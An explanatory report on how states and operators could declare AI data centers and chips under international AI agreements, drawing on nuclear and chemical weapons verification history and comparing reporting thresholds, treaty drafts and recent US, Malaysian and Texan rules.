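# Declarations of AI data centers and the problem of undeclared facilities

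## What a declaration is, and how nuclear and chemical declarations fell short

An AI data center is a building, or a group of nearby buildings under one owner or operator, that houses AI chips. AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU, are processors built to train or run AI models. A declaration is a formal report in which a state or an operator lists its large AI data centers and the chips in each. States have long filed comparable reports on nuclear material and on chemical weapons and plants, and several proposals for agreements on advanced AI would extend the practice to AI data centers. A verifier, which could be another state, an international body or a domestic regulator, would then check the declaration by sending inspectors to the listed sites. An undeclared facility is a site that the state or operator left off the list even though it is large enough to belong there.

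At its simplest, a declaration would give each site's location, its owner and operator, and the number and type of chips inside. Because chip models differ widely in speed, capacity can be stated in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing capacity of a single H100 chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, proposes a broader declaration. Owners would report their large clusters of chips, and users would report what they ran on those clusters, including model weights, training data and code. Reports of ownership reveal much less than reports of use, because a list of buildings and chip counts does little for a competitor, while weights and algorithms are an AI company's core property. An enemy could use the list to pick military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when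 they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

Without declarations, a verifier may not know where all the large collections of chips are. Suppose states agree to train no model above a certain size until it has passed safety tests. Training a model near the frontier takes thousands of chips working for months, so a verifier who knows every large collection can ask what each one was used for in that time. If some collections are unknown, the forbidden training run can take place there, and even perfect knowledge of the others will not reveal it. Attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its identity or the software it runs, does not solve this problem, because the verifier has no reason to expect a statement from a chip nobody has listed.

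A verifier could in principle count something other than chips, and Baker and colleagues considered electrical power and algorithms. Power has so many other uses that accounting for it would mean monitoring much of the economy, and algorithms and data take up too little physical space to track. Chips are more practical to count because they are specialized and, in bulk, take up enough space to be found.

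### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if everything stated in it is true, and complete if it includes everything the rules require. Suppose an operator declares three data centers with 20,000 chips each. Inspectors visit all three, count 20,000 chips at each, and conclude that the declaration is correct. If the operator also has a fourth data center in another province, the declaration is incomplete, but the three visits may not reveal it. Checking completeness therefore requires looking for data centers beyond the declared sites.

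Baker and colleagues built their framework around this difference. They start from the aim of showing that all large-scale use of AI chips follows the agreed rules, and they break it into four subgoals:

- 1.A: the declared uses of AI chips are what the declaration states them to be;
- 1.B: those uses comply with the rules;
- 2.A: nobody is making undeclared large-scale use of declared clusters;
- 2.B: nobody has an undeclared large-scale cluster that could serve for violations.

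If all four hold, it follows logically that no large-scale violation is possible. Subgoals 2.A and 2.B both concern completeness, but they call for different work. Subgoal 2.A covers undeclared training runs in known data centers, where the verifier can visit and meter the chips and question people about them. Subgoal 2.B is the problem of undeclared facilities, where the verifier must first find a hidden cluster. The cluster may have its own building or occupy part of a known data center, and Baker and colleagues also include chips spread across many places under one controller.

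Baker and colleagues reason that a violator who knows the odds will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection, so one weak subgoal limits the whole system. If the four chances are p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄, the system catches that violator with a probability of about min(p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄). Suppose inspectors would catch a false report or a misused cluster 90% of the time, but a hidden cluster only 30% of the time. The system would then catch the violator about 30% of the time, and money spent on raising the 90% to 100% would be wasted. This reasoning assumes that all routes cost the violator about the same, which may not be true, since a secret data center costs far more than a secret job in an existing one.

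A violator could also split the work. With a threshold of 10,000 chips, a state might misuse 6,000 in a declared data center and hide another 6,000 elsewhere, so that neither part counts as large-scale. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer against this, for instance setting the threshold for each separate check at half the overall figure. Both parts would then exceed the 5,000-chip threshold.

A declaration is useful even when the state lies in it. Baker, the lead author of the RAND paper, points out in an earlier review, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), that detailed reporting forces a deceiver to tell detailed lies. To refute a false national total of missiles, a rival needs to know about most of the state's missile bases, but if the state reports a figure for every base, one inspection can be enough. Other documents can also contradict a lie. Syria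 told nuclear inspectors that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping papers gave the purpose as acid filtration. The buyer, Syria's atomic energy agency, had also stopped the deliveries after the destruction of a building that the inspectors suspected had been a reactor.

### Nuclear safeguards before and after Iraq

Most AI proposals borrow from the system of nuclear safeguards. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The checks focus on uranium and plutonium because obtaining weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb. The basic contract between a state and the agency is called a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Baker describes how these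 agreements work in practice.

The state first reports every facility on its territory that holds nuclear material, apart from uranium mines, uranium mills and certain waste sites. It also gives the agency the facilities' designs, which inspectors compare with the buildings. Each operator then keeps accounts of how much material arrives, leaves and remains, usually for several areas within a facility. Inspectors come every month, every three months or every year, depending on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon. They count items, weigh containers, measure radiation and collect samples for laboratory analysis. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched the stored material. When the figures don't match, the agency asks for an explanation, repeats the measurements or requests more access than usual.

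Inspectors cannot measure everything, but sampling can give them a high chance of detecting tampering. They take quick, rough measurements of many containers to detect whether a few have been emptied, and careful measurements of a random selection to detect whether a little has been taken from many. Suppose a facility holds a large number N of containers and the operator has tampered with d of them. If inspectors choose n at random and their instruments are reliable, the chance that they miss every altered container is about (1 − d/N)ⁿ. With one container in ten altered, 22 measurements give a 90% chance of detection and 29 give 95%, which is the range the IAEA aims for with the most sensitive material. This formula applies only to a known population of containers. Those at a secret plant are outside that population, so taking more measurements at declared plants does not make inspectors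 more likely to discover the secret one.

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement and received inspectors while it ran a secret weapons program, partly in buildings next to the facilities they visited. The IAEA did not notice. Outsiders learned of the program only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. By Baker's account, Iraq had nearly succeeded in making nuclear weapons.

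The agency's assigned task was to check material at known facilities, and it had not failed at that. The negotiators of the agreements had largely disregarded undeclared facilities. Baker collected experts' explanations for this but warned that the experts offer little evidence for them. According to these experts, the negotiators expected national intelligence services to find secret plants and report them. They also thought that most states could not build a complete fuel cycle of their own, that far-reaching access for inspectors was politically impossible, and that the agency had no good technical means of searching anyway. Iraq proved the belief about intelligence services wrong. In Baker's judgment, the other beliefs were reasonable at the time but later stopped being so, and the agreements were too rigid to adapt.

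After 1991 the IAEA began using some powers it had always had, such as asking for design information earlier and taking environmental samples. It also negotiated a new template, the Additional Protocol, which a state can accept in addition to its safeguards agreement. The protocol made three changes that bear on whether a state's declaration is complete.

States now also declare mines and mills, closed-down facilities, other buildings on a nuclear facility's site, research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make equipment such as centrifuges. Honest entries give inspectors more leads. For example, if a store of nuclear waste contains less plutonium than it should, someone may have extracted the missing plutonium elsewhere. Omissions can be just as informative, because states seldom have a peaceful reason to conceal a centrifuge factory. If inspectors find one that a state was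 required to declare, that is strong evidence that the state is hiding something worse.

Inspectors also gain "complementary access", which lets them visit the newly declared locations at 24 hours' notice and, with some conditions, any other location in the country. At locations outside the declaration, they take samples first, and may look around and take measurements if the samples don't resolve the question. A state that cannot grant access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency at neighboring locations or by other means.

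The third change is the wide use of environmental sampling. An inspector wipes a cloth over a surface, and a laboratory looks for particles of nuclear material that the state's account does not explain. Such particles can remain after the equipment is gone.

The IAEA depends on tips from national intelligence services to know where to look. Baker considers these tips irreplaceable, but the services share them informally and at their own discretion. The IAEA also runs its own analyses, but it has no independent procedure for finding undeclared facilities that is nearly as thorough as its work at declared ones. The protocol mainly gave it the right to act on a tip. That right matters because a sample from the site might convince the many governments that would not accept an accusation based only on another government's intelligence.

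### The record of the nuclear systems

Baker went through the known history of nuclear verification up to 2023 and looked for violations that each system had missed.

| System | Means of finding undeclared sites or activity | Known record up to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive safeguards agreements alone | Very limited; inspectors worked at declared facilities | Missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, as well as weapons research in Yugoslavia and purchases by South Korea |
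| Safeguards agreements with an Additional Protocol | Intelligence tips, wider declarations, complementary access, sampling | No known major failure; sampling exposed undeclared activity in Iran |
| INF Treaty, START I and New START, between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia | Satellites and other national technical means; inspectors visited declared sites only | One allegation of a serious secret violation, a banned Russian missile |
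| Bans on nuclear tests | Sensors, now a network of about 300 stations | No clear violation; the network detected all six known North Korean tests |

Systems designed for declared facilities worked well there, and Baker found no state that had diverted a significant quantity of material from one under a comprehensive agreement. The failures came from places that the declarations left out. Checking a state's accounts did occasionally reveal a larger problem, as in North Korea, where the first inspections showed that the state had processed more plutonium than it admitted.

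The clean record of the stronger systems is weaker evidence that they work than it first appears, because they have had few tests. States began to apply Additional Protocols only in the late 1990s, and Baker knew of no state that had tried to build or run a secret fuel-cycle plant while under one. The protocol may have deterred attempts, or the states that wanted a bomb may have stayed out of it, since it is voluntary and many states have not joined. The record is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

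Iran is the nearest thing to a test. IAEA inspectors used their right of access to take samples at three suspected sites and found uranium particles produced by human activity at all three. States had pointed out at least some of these sites to the inspectors. The method detected undeclared activity, but it did not show what the activity had been, because Iran cooperated only partly. Baker could not establish how much time had passed before the agency found out.

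The IAEA takes years to determine whether a country has undeclared nuclear material or activities, even when the country gives little cause for alarm. For 2021 it reported on 132 states that had both a safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, and it was still evaluating this question in 60 of them. In 2019, before the pandemic, the figure was 62 of 131, so the delay was normal.

Nobody knows how many secret weapons programs have never been discovered. Baker gives two reasons to think there are few. A state that wants a bomb for deterrence or prestige has to let others know about it, and new governments tend to expose the programs of old ones. Both reasons are weaker for AI, because a state could benefit commercially or militarily from a secretly trained model without ever announcing where it was trained.

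### Chemical weapons: Libya and Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires two kinds of declaration. A state that possesses chemical weapons must declare them and the plants that made them, and must destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. The treaty's definition of a chemical weapon includes munitions, devices and equipment intended for prohibited use, as well as toxic chemicals. Every member state must also declare civilian plants that make or use certain listed chemicals above set amounts, and inspectors visit some of these plants. The industrial declarations resemble what an AI agreement would need, because they cover a large, private and mostly harmless industry.

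By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all declared chemical weapons stockpiles. This did not cover undeclared stockpiles, and the cases of two countries show how significant that limit is.

Libya's nuclear and chemical declarations were both incomplete. According to Baker's list, Libya built secret nuclear facilities while under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004 and declared a stock of mustard agent. After rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, the new authorities declared artillery shells and more mustard agent that his government had concealed.

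Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, under threat of air strikes after a chemical attack near Damascus, and declared chemical weapons at 26 locations. It shipped the declared chemicals abroad in 2014, and the OPCW (2026) confirms that other member states have destroyed all of them. This was a success if judged only by the declaration's correctness, but inspectors soon found inconsistencies in it, and a special team spent the following decade asking about them. By October 2024, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights, Syria had amended its declaration 20 times, each time disclosing more of the program. The OPCW (2026) reported in February that it had raised 26 issues since 2014 and resolved 7. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions.

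For ten years, the inspectors knew that Syria's declaration was incomplete but could not say what was missing or where it was. Bashar al-Assad's government fell on 8 December 2024, and within months the new authorities were admitting OPCW teams, handing over documents and making former weapons experts available for interviews. The teams visited 19 sites in 2025, 4 of them declared and 15 suspected. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025) said that the former government had deliberately left out important parts of the program, and that at least two more locations should have been declared.

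In May 2026, inspectors found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets at several undeclared locations in Syria, and the OPCW had reason to suspect about 100 sites beyond the original 26 (Associated Press, *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). Some of the rockets were of the type used in the 2013 attack. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, credited the new government's help with access and documents (UN Geneva, 2026). Syria's representative cited 32 visits by inspectors and more than 60,000 pages of documents (Global Issues, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026, a reprint of a UN News story). At the same Security Council meeting, France warned that the find was only beginning to show how much Assad's government had hidden, while Russia questioned the OPCW's impartiality.

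The latest account, from 24 November 2026, is *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a Syrian state news agency report on a speech by the OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior. According to the report, Syria had added 42 of the bombs found in May to its declaration, and the OPCW verified their destruction in August, the first such destruction in the country since 2014. In early November, a team identified what it believes to be equipment for producing or using chemical weapons. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) gives the same account of the bombs, so the Syrian agency is not the only source for the central facts.

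More than twelve years passed between Syria's declaration and the discovery of these munitions. Even with a willing government, the search took another seventeen months because of mines, air strikes, a lack of money and regions that Damascus did not fully control. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Arms Control Today (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*) that he does not "believe that we'll be able to have a 100-percent accurate declaration". If a government that wants to disclose everything cannot be sure its own declaration is complete, an outside verifier should not expect to prove it.

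### Where AI chips differ

Some of the methods that rescued the nuclear system have no counterpart for AI. Uranium and plutonium give off radiation and leave particles on walls and floors, and chemical agents leave residues that a laboratory can identify. An AI chip leaves no chemical or isotopic trace of the work it has done. If an operator empties a building before inspectors arrive, they can't learn by swabbing the floor that 10,000 chips were there last month or what anyone trained on them. They would have to rely on evidence from the building's electrical and cooling equipment, from records and from people, all of which could have an innocent explanation.

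AI chips also have mostly lawful uses. A bomb filled with nerve agent is a violation wherever inspectors find it, and a hidden enrichment plant is nearly as strong evidence of one, but a hall full of AI chips may be serving a bank, a university or a film studio. Its absence from a declaration could mean a secret weapons project, a company's wish for privacy or a clerk's mistake. The verifier would have to establish what the chips were doing before anyone could call the omission serious. The large number of legitimate buyers also makes a suspicious one harder to pick out.

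The amount of undeclared computing hardware that matters will also change over time. The IAEA uses fixed estimates of the material one weapon requires, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. Critics call these figures too high, but the underlying physics does not change from year to year. Baker and colleagues expect the number of chips needed for a given AI capability to keep falling as chips and algorithms improve, and they doubt that verification can hold back any fixed capability indefinitely. A hidden cluster too small to matter when an agreement takes effect may therefore matter a few years later.

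Despite these disadvantages, verifying AI declarations has one large advantage, which is that few firms design advanced AI chips and even fewer can manufacture them. By contrast, uranium is mined in many countries, and many chemical plants could make dangerous chemicals. Comprehensive safeguards agreements left out uranium mines and mills, so the IAEA's accounts began partway down the supply chain. For AI chips, a verifier could start at the factory with a count of every chip made, then ask the owners where the chips went.

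## Deciding which data centers and chips must be declared

A count of every chip made helps a verifier only if the rules say who must account for the chips, which ones they must report and how often. These rules also determine what counts as an omission. If an agreement covers only sites with 10,000 chips or more, an operator can leave a 9,000-chip site undeclared without violating it.

### Who declares, and in what unit

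One company may own a data center building, another the AI chips inside it, and a third may rent computing time on those chips and resell it. In colocation, where a landlord supplies space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own hardware, the landlord may not know who ultimately uses the hardware. Royce Tan, an analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), made this point about Malaysia, where confidentiality agreements with clients also bind most operators. If only building operators had to make declarations, regulators could therefore get accurate addresses but unreliable chip counts. The owner of the chips knows how many it bought, but may know little about the rest of the building.

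A treaty binds states, so the state would submit the final list. It can pass on only what companies have told it, which may be very little. Malaysian authorities have approved 117 data center projects, yet the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on 1 December 2026, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." According to Bloomberg's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*, he had asked Washington for the buyers' names.

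A state that wants to declare its chips first needs a domestic reporting law. The law could require the building operator and the chip owner to file separately, so that the regulator can compare their reports. If a chip owner lists 5,000 chips at an address that no operator has reported, the regulator learns of the site without sending anyone to look for it. The comparison does not help where one company owns both the building and the chips.

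The law must also define the unit of declaration, which can be a site, a cluster of connected chips, or an individual chip. A list of sites gives inspectors addresses, but the size of a training run depends on how many chips can work together, and those chips may be spread across several sites. A list of individual chips with serial numbers makes movements easier to trace but takes more work to maintain. The law can combine all three units by using the size of the cluster to decide whether a declaration is required, then requiring the declaration to list the cluster's sites and chips.

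### Four measures of size

The simplest threshold is a number of chips, but chips differ too much in speed for it to work for long. Nvidia's B200 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as the H100, so 1,000 B200s have about as much computing power as 2,300 H100s. A threshold based on computing power accounts for this difference. US export rules use a unit called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. It is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which have half as many bits, so its TPP is about the same for both.

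Memory also limits what a cluster can do, because the chips must hold the model and the intermediate results of its training. Nvidia's H200 has the same rated speed as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. Ten H200s therefore have more memory than sixteen H100s, but count as the smaller cluster under a threshold based on computing power.

Electricity is a convenient basis for a threshold because utilities already meter it, but a meter cannot distinguish AI chips from other computers. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* gives the rated power of an H100 as 700 watts and that of a B200 as 1,000, and notes that neither necessarily draws its rated power in use. Processors, storage, networking and cooling add amounts that vary from site to site. If the other computing equipment adds 60% to the power of the chips, and cooling and electrical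 losses add another 20% to that total, a site needs about 1.3 kilowatts for each H100. A threshold of 25 megawatts would then cover sites with roughly 19,000 or more H100s, but it would also cover a cryptocurrency mine that uses as much power and has no AI chips.

### Registration and consolidation in the MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, has drafted a treaty that contains all these choices. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt progress toward AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. The draft would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that make up training, and would require approval and monitoring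 for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The authors call their numbers guesses that need further study and acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

The duty to register applies to any "covered chip cluster", which the current draft defines as a set of chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over any network. The draft gives three eight-chip H100 servers in one building as an example.

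Each state would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to find its covered clusters and submit a register of them to the coalition's technical body. The register would give the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The state would update it at least every 90 days and announce any planned transfer of chips 14 days ahead, so that the technical body could approve the move and inspectors could watch it. Broken and surplus chips would stay on the register until the technical body certified their destruction, so that a state could not explain missing chips by claiming it had thrown them away.

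Within the same 120 days, the state would have to bring all covered clusters into declared facilities that inspectors can reach, for instance within 12 hours of an international airport. A large data center could stay where it is and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. If a state still had too many sites to monitor, the technical body could require it to merge some of them.

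Scher and colleagues consider this consolidation the only feasible option at present, short of destroying the chips, because current chips have too little built-in security for reliable remote monitoring. They cite an estimate that suitable mechanisms would take two to five years to develop. Consolidation also makes it easier for other states to watch the chips, or to disable them if the host state breaks the agreement, so the host state may dislike the plan.

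The limit of 16 follows from the limits on training. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and the authors assume that training makes use of half that speed. The time that n chips need for a run of C operations is then

t = C / (n × 0.5 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵) seconds.

For n = 16, an unregistered cluster could complete a run of 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins, in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private person would cross the registration threshold by accident.

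A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce. The authors think that data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Their declaration threshold is therefore well below the size that, by their own assessment, a verifier could reliably find without the host state's help. They expect domestic authorities to use sales records, interviews and police powers to find the facilities a verifier would miss. That may work against a company that hides chips from its government, but they concede that it may not be enough against a government that undermines its own search.

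They also considered starting with the largest sites. In one version, states would declare and centralize every data center above 100,000 H100e in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the following 30. This would give inspectors and intelligence services time to build up their capacity, but it would also give a dishonest state more time to hide its smaller clusters.

### Networks of sites below the threshold

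The first version of the draft measured clusters by computing power alone. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains why this was not enough. In distributed training, many small groups of chips, called nodes, each work on a different part of the training data and exchange their results over the internet. The draft already prohibited unregistered networks of this kind, since it counted chips that work together as one cluster even when they are far apart. But the prohibition was hard to enforce because an inspector who found one node would see a cluster of lawful size, and its owner could deny any connection to the others.

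A member of MIRI's staff reviewed the published experiments on distributed training and built a simulator that extrapolates from them to larger networks than anyone has tried. Because of the results, the group added the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. Without it, a node could stay under the limit on computing power but handle much more of a large model by using chips with a lot of memory for their speed. The memory limit reduces the number of those chips that each unregistered node can contain.

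MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on such a network and forces the evader to use five times as many nodes. These figures come from a summary published before the full research report, and they depend on extrapolating beyond existing experiments. The higher cost might not deter a government that could already afford the project. The extra nodes are probably the greater obstacle, because each one needs premises, electricity, an internet connection and technicians.

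If each node independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of exposing the whole network, a network of m nodes has a (1 − 0.0001)ᵐ chance of going undetected for the year, which is 82% for 2,000 nodes and 37% for 10,000. Real nodes would not be independent, since they would share suppliers and staff, and an inspector might find one without recognizing that it belonged to a network. MIRI expects such a network to need tens of thousands of nodes and relies on whistleblowers and challenge inspections to expose the connections between them.

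The memory limit also burdens honest owners. A university with ten H200s would have to register under the second version but not under the first.

### What governments have asked for

No government has yet imposed a lasting general duty to declare AI chips. The United States came close in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster. The interim threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second within one data center, equal to about 100,000 H100s working on 16-bit numbers. Owners had to report the cluster's location and total computing power, but not the number of chips. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

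The US government has since concentrated on exports. A week before the revocation, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the rule exempted shipments of up to 26.9 million TPP per recipient per year. That is about 1,700 H100s. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and rescinded it in November 2026.

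The replacement is an interim rule on remote access, which BIS (2026) says is intended to prevent anyone from circumventing export restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". It took effect on 19 November 2026 and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). A supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That threshold equals about 758 H100 chips, each rated at 15,824 TPP. TechCrunch put the number at roughly 750, according to UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers*.

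This threshold measures the computing power provided to particular customers, not the size of the data center. A site with 100,000 chips and no such customers is not covered, while a site that rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company is. The rule does add up capacity across "linked data centers" that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A declaration threshold will need a similar provision, or an operator could divide one large cluster among several addresses and declare none of them.

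The rule requires chip counts in one narrow case. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license, but US-headquartered recipients are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the report's contents include the product, its TPP, the quantity and the final destination. These reports record deliveries, so they do not show how many chips are at a site today.

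The rule's treatment of data centers that refuse to answer questions is also useful for a declaration system. If a data center will not say who its customers are, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt first, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A data center that refuses to answer therefore risks losing its supply of chips. But the rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS used to tell companies that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls, and it had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

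Malaysia's proposed law would require operators to disclose the number of AI chips they import, their electricity use, the locations of their facilities, and the identities of operators and large customers. The Straits Times reports that the bill should reach Parliament in 2027 if the government approves it. The requirement would apply only to chips under US export control, so operators would not have to declare Chinese-made chips outside those controls, however powerful. The minister has not said whether operators would have to give models and serial numbers or whether anyone would inspect the sites. Tom's Hardware argues that reliable checks would require physical inventories or some way to track individual chips.

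Other reporting laws cover resource use. Under the European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive, data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment report their energy performance every year. In TechTarget's interview *Regulation watch*, Subodha Kumar of Temple University lists the usual measures, including water use, carbon intensity and power usage effectiveness (PUE, a site's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment). The directive does not require chip counts. On the assumptions above, about 450 H100s would reach 500 kilowatts, so the directive should cover many AI sites too small for other laws, along with a much larger number of ordinary data centers.

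On 3 August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers seeking to connect to the state's main power grid and paused new connections until the audit was complete. The order's requirements, as listed in Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026), cover each project's financing, projected power use, water use, effects on neighbors and ownership, but not its chips. The grid operator, ERCOT, turned the order into a questionnaire of more than 250 questions. Press accounts of the questionnaire mention noise levels, tax breaks and coordinates, but no chip counts.

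By early December, ERCOT had answers for 95% of the projects. It planned to complete its report by 10 December and discuss it with the state's utility commission on 17 December. It had also asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their individual answers. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that the developers of only six projects were open to this. ERCOT believed this was partly because developers did not want to reveal exact locations, so it offered to publish the county instead.

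The audit shows that a regulator can collect detailed reports from several hundred projects within four months if it can withhold something they need, in this case a grid connection. Relying on connections also limited the audit's coverage. Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) notes that the pause left out projects with approved connections already under construction, data centers that generate their own power and need no connection, and parts of Texas on other grids. A declaration law that relied on grid connections would miss some of the same sites.

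Another obstacle is that developers may require local officials to keep a project confidential. Some Texas lawmakers have proposed making all agreements between data centers and municipalities public (Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*). Such a law could reveal that a project exists and who is behind it, but it would reveal the number of chips only if the agreement included it.

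### A declaration for an invented site

The table shows how an operator might fill in a declaration for a site of 100,000 chips. The site and the companies are invented.

| Field | Entry | What a verifier does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Location and buildings | Coordinates of two halls and a substation, with floor plans | Directs inspectors there and compares the plans with satellite images |
| Operator and building owner | Northfield Compute; Northfield Land | Requests records, and looks for the same companies at other addresses |
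| Chip owner | Halden Cloud, all chips | Compares the entry with Halden's own report and purchases |
| Chips | 80,000 H100s and 20,000 B200s, about 126,000 H100e | Counts chips on site and subtracts them from the number sold |
| Serial numbers | File with 100,000 entries | Checks a sample, and searches all declarations for duplicates |
| Network | Both halls form one cluster; no shared workloads with other sites | Decides whether to add chips elsewhere to this cluster |
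| Electricity | Peak of 146 megawatts, PUE of 1.2 | Compares the figures with the utility's meter |
| Changes in the last 90 days | 2,000 H100s received from Halden's Eastport site; 300 failed chips in storage | Looks for the matching entry in Eastport's declaration |
| Planned changes | 10,000 B200s due in three months | Arranges to observe the delivery |
| Signature | Named officer of each company | Knows whom to hold responsible for a false entry |

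The electricity entry fits the declared chips. At their rated power, 80,000 H100s and 20,000 B200s draw 76 megawatts. Adding 60% for other computing equipment gives about 122 megawatts, and multiplying by the PUE gives 146. Estimating the number of chips from the site's electricity use is much less precise. A verifier who knew only that the site drew 146 megawatts would estimate about 118,000 chips if they assumed H100s and an excellent PUE of 1.1, or about 54,000 if they assumed B200s and a poor PUE of 1.7. Verifiers can therefore use a meter reading to catch a badly wrong declaration, but not to confirm the number of chips.

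Several entries also give the verifier information about other places. If the Eastport declaration omits the 2,000 H100s, one of the two forms is wrong. If there is no Eastport declaration, the verifier has learned of a site that may be missing from the list. The total of 100,000 chips can provide such a lead only if someone compares it with sales.

Filing every 90 days leaves gaps. By the formula above, 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 12 days, so a new cluster could finish such a run before its first report was due. The MIRI draft covers this with its 14 days' notice of transfers. Relying on shorter reporting intervals alone would take more work. The reluctance in Texas suggests that operators would resist a public register. A confidential one has a precedent in START I, whose agreement on exchanging site coordinates was classified.

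### Thresholds of 16, 750 and 10,000 chips

The table compares thresholds for a hypothetical country with 40 sites that average 50,000 H100s, 400 sites that average 2,000 and 10,000 sites that average 40. Each of the 400 has more than 750 chips but fewer than 10,000, and each of the smallest has more than 16 but fewer than 750. The comparison assumes that every site files four times a year and that each filing takes 10 hours of work, regardless of the site's size. The training times are how long a single cluster right at the threshold would take to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

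| Threshold in H100s | Sites that must declare | Share of chips covered | Hours of paperwork per year | Time to train DeepSeek-V3 at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10,440 | 100% | 417,600 | 6 years |
| 750 | 440 | 88% | 17,600 | 47 days |
| 10,000 | 40 | 63% | 1,600 | 3.5 days |

A threshold of 10,000 chips takes less than one full-time job's worth of paperwork and still covers most of the chips. It would be adequate for an agreement limited to the largest models, because 10,000 H100s would need about four months for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. It would be far too high for the MIRI draft, because such a cluster could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours. It would also leave 1.2 million chips legally undeclared, which would make a hidden cluster hard to distinguish from the legal undeclared ones.

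A threshold of 750 chips adds 400 sites and about eight full-time jobs. It leaves 400,000 chips undeclared, but each group of them would need more than six weeks to train a model like DeepSeek-V3. Declaring every cluster of more than 16 chips would take the equivalent of about 200 full-time employees, not counting the verifier's staff. Moving the chips in the 10,000 smallest clusters to larger sites would reduce that number, but their owners would have to pay for the move.

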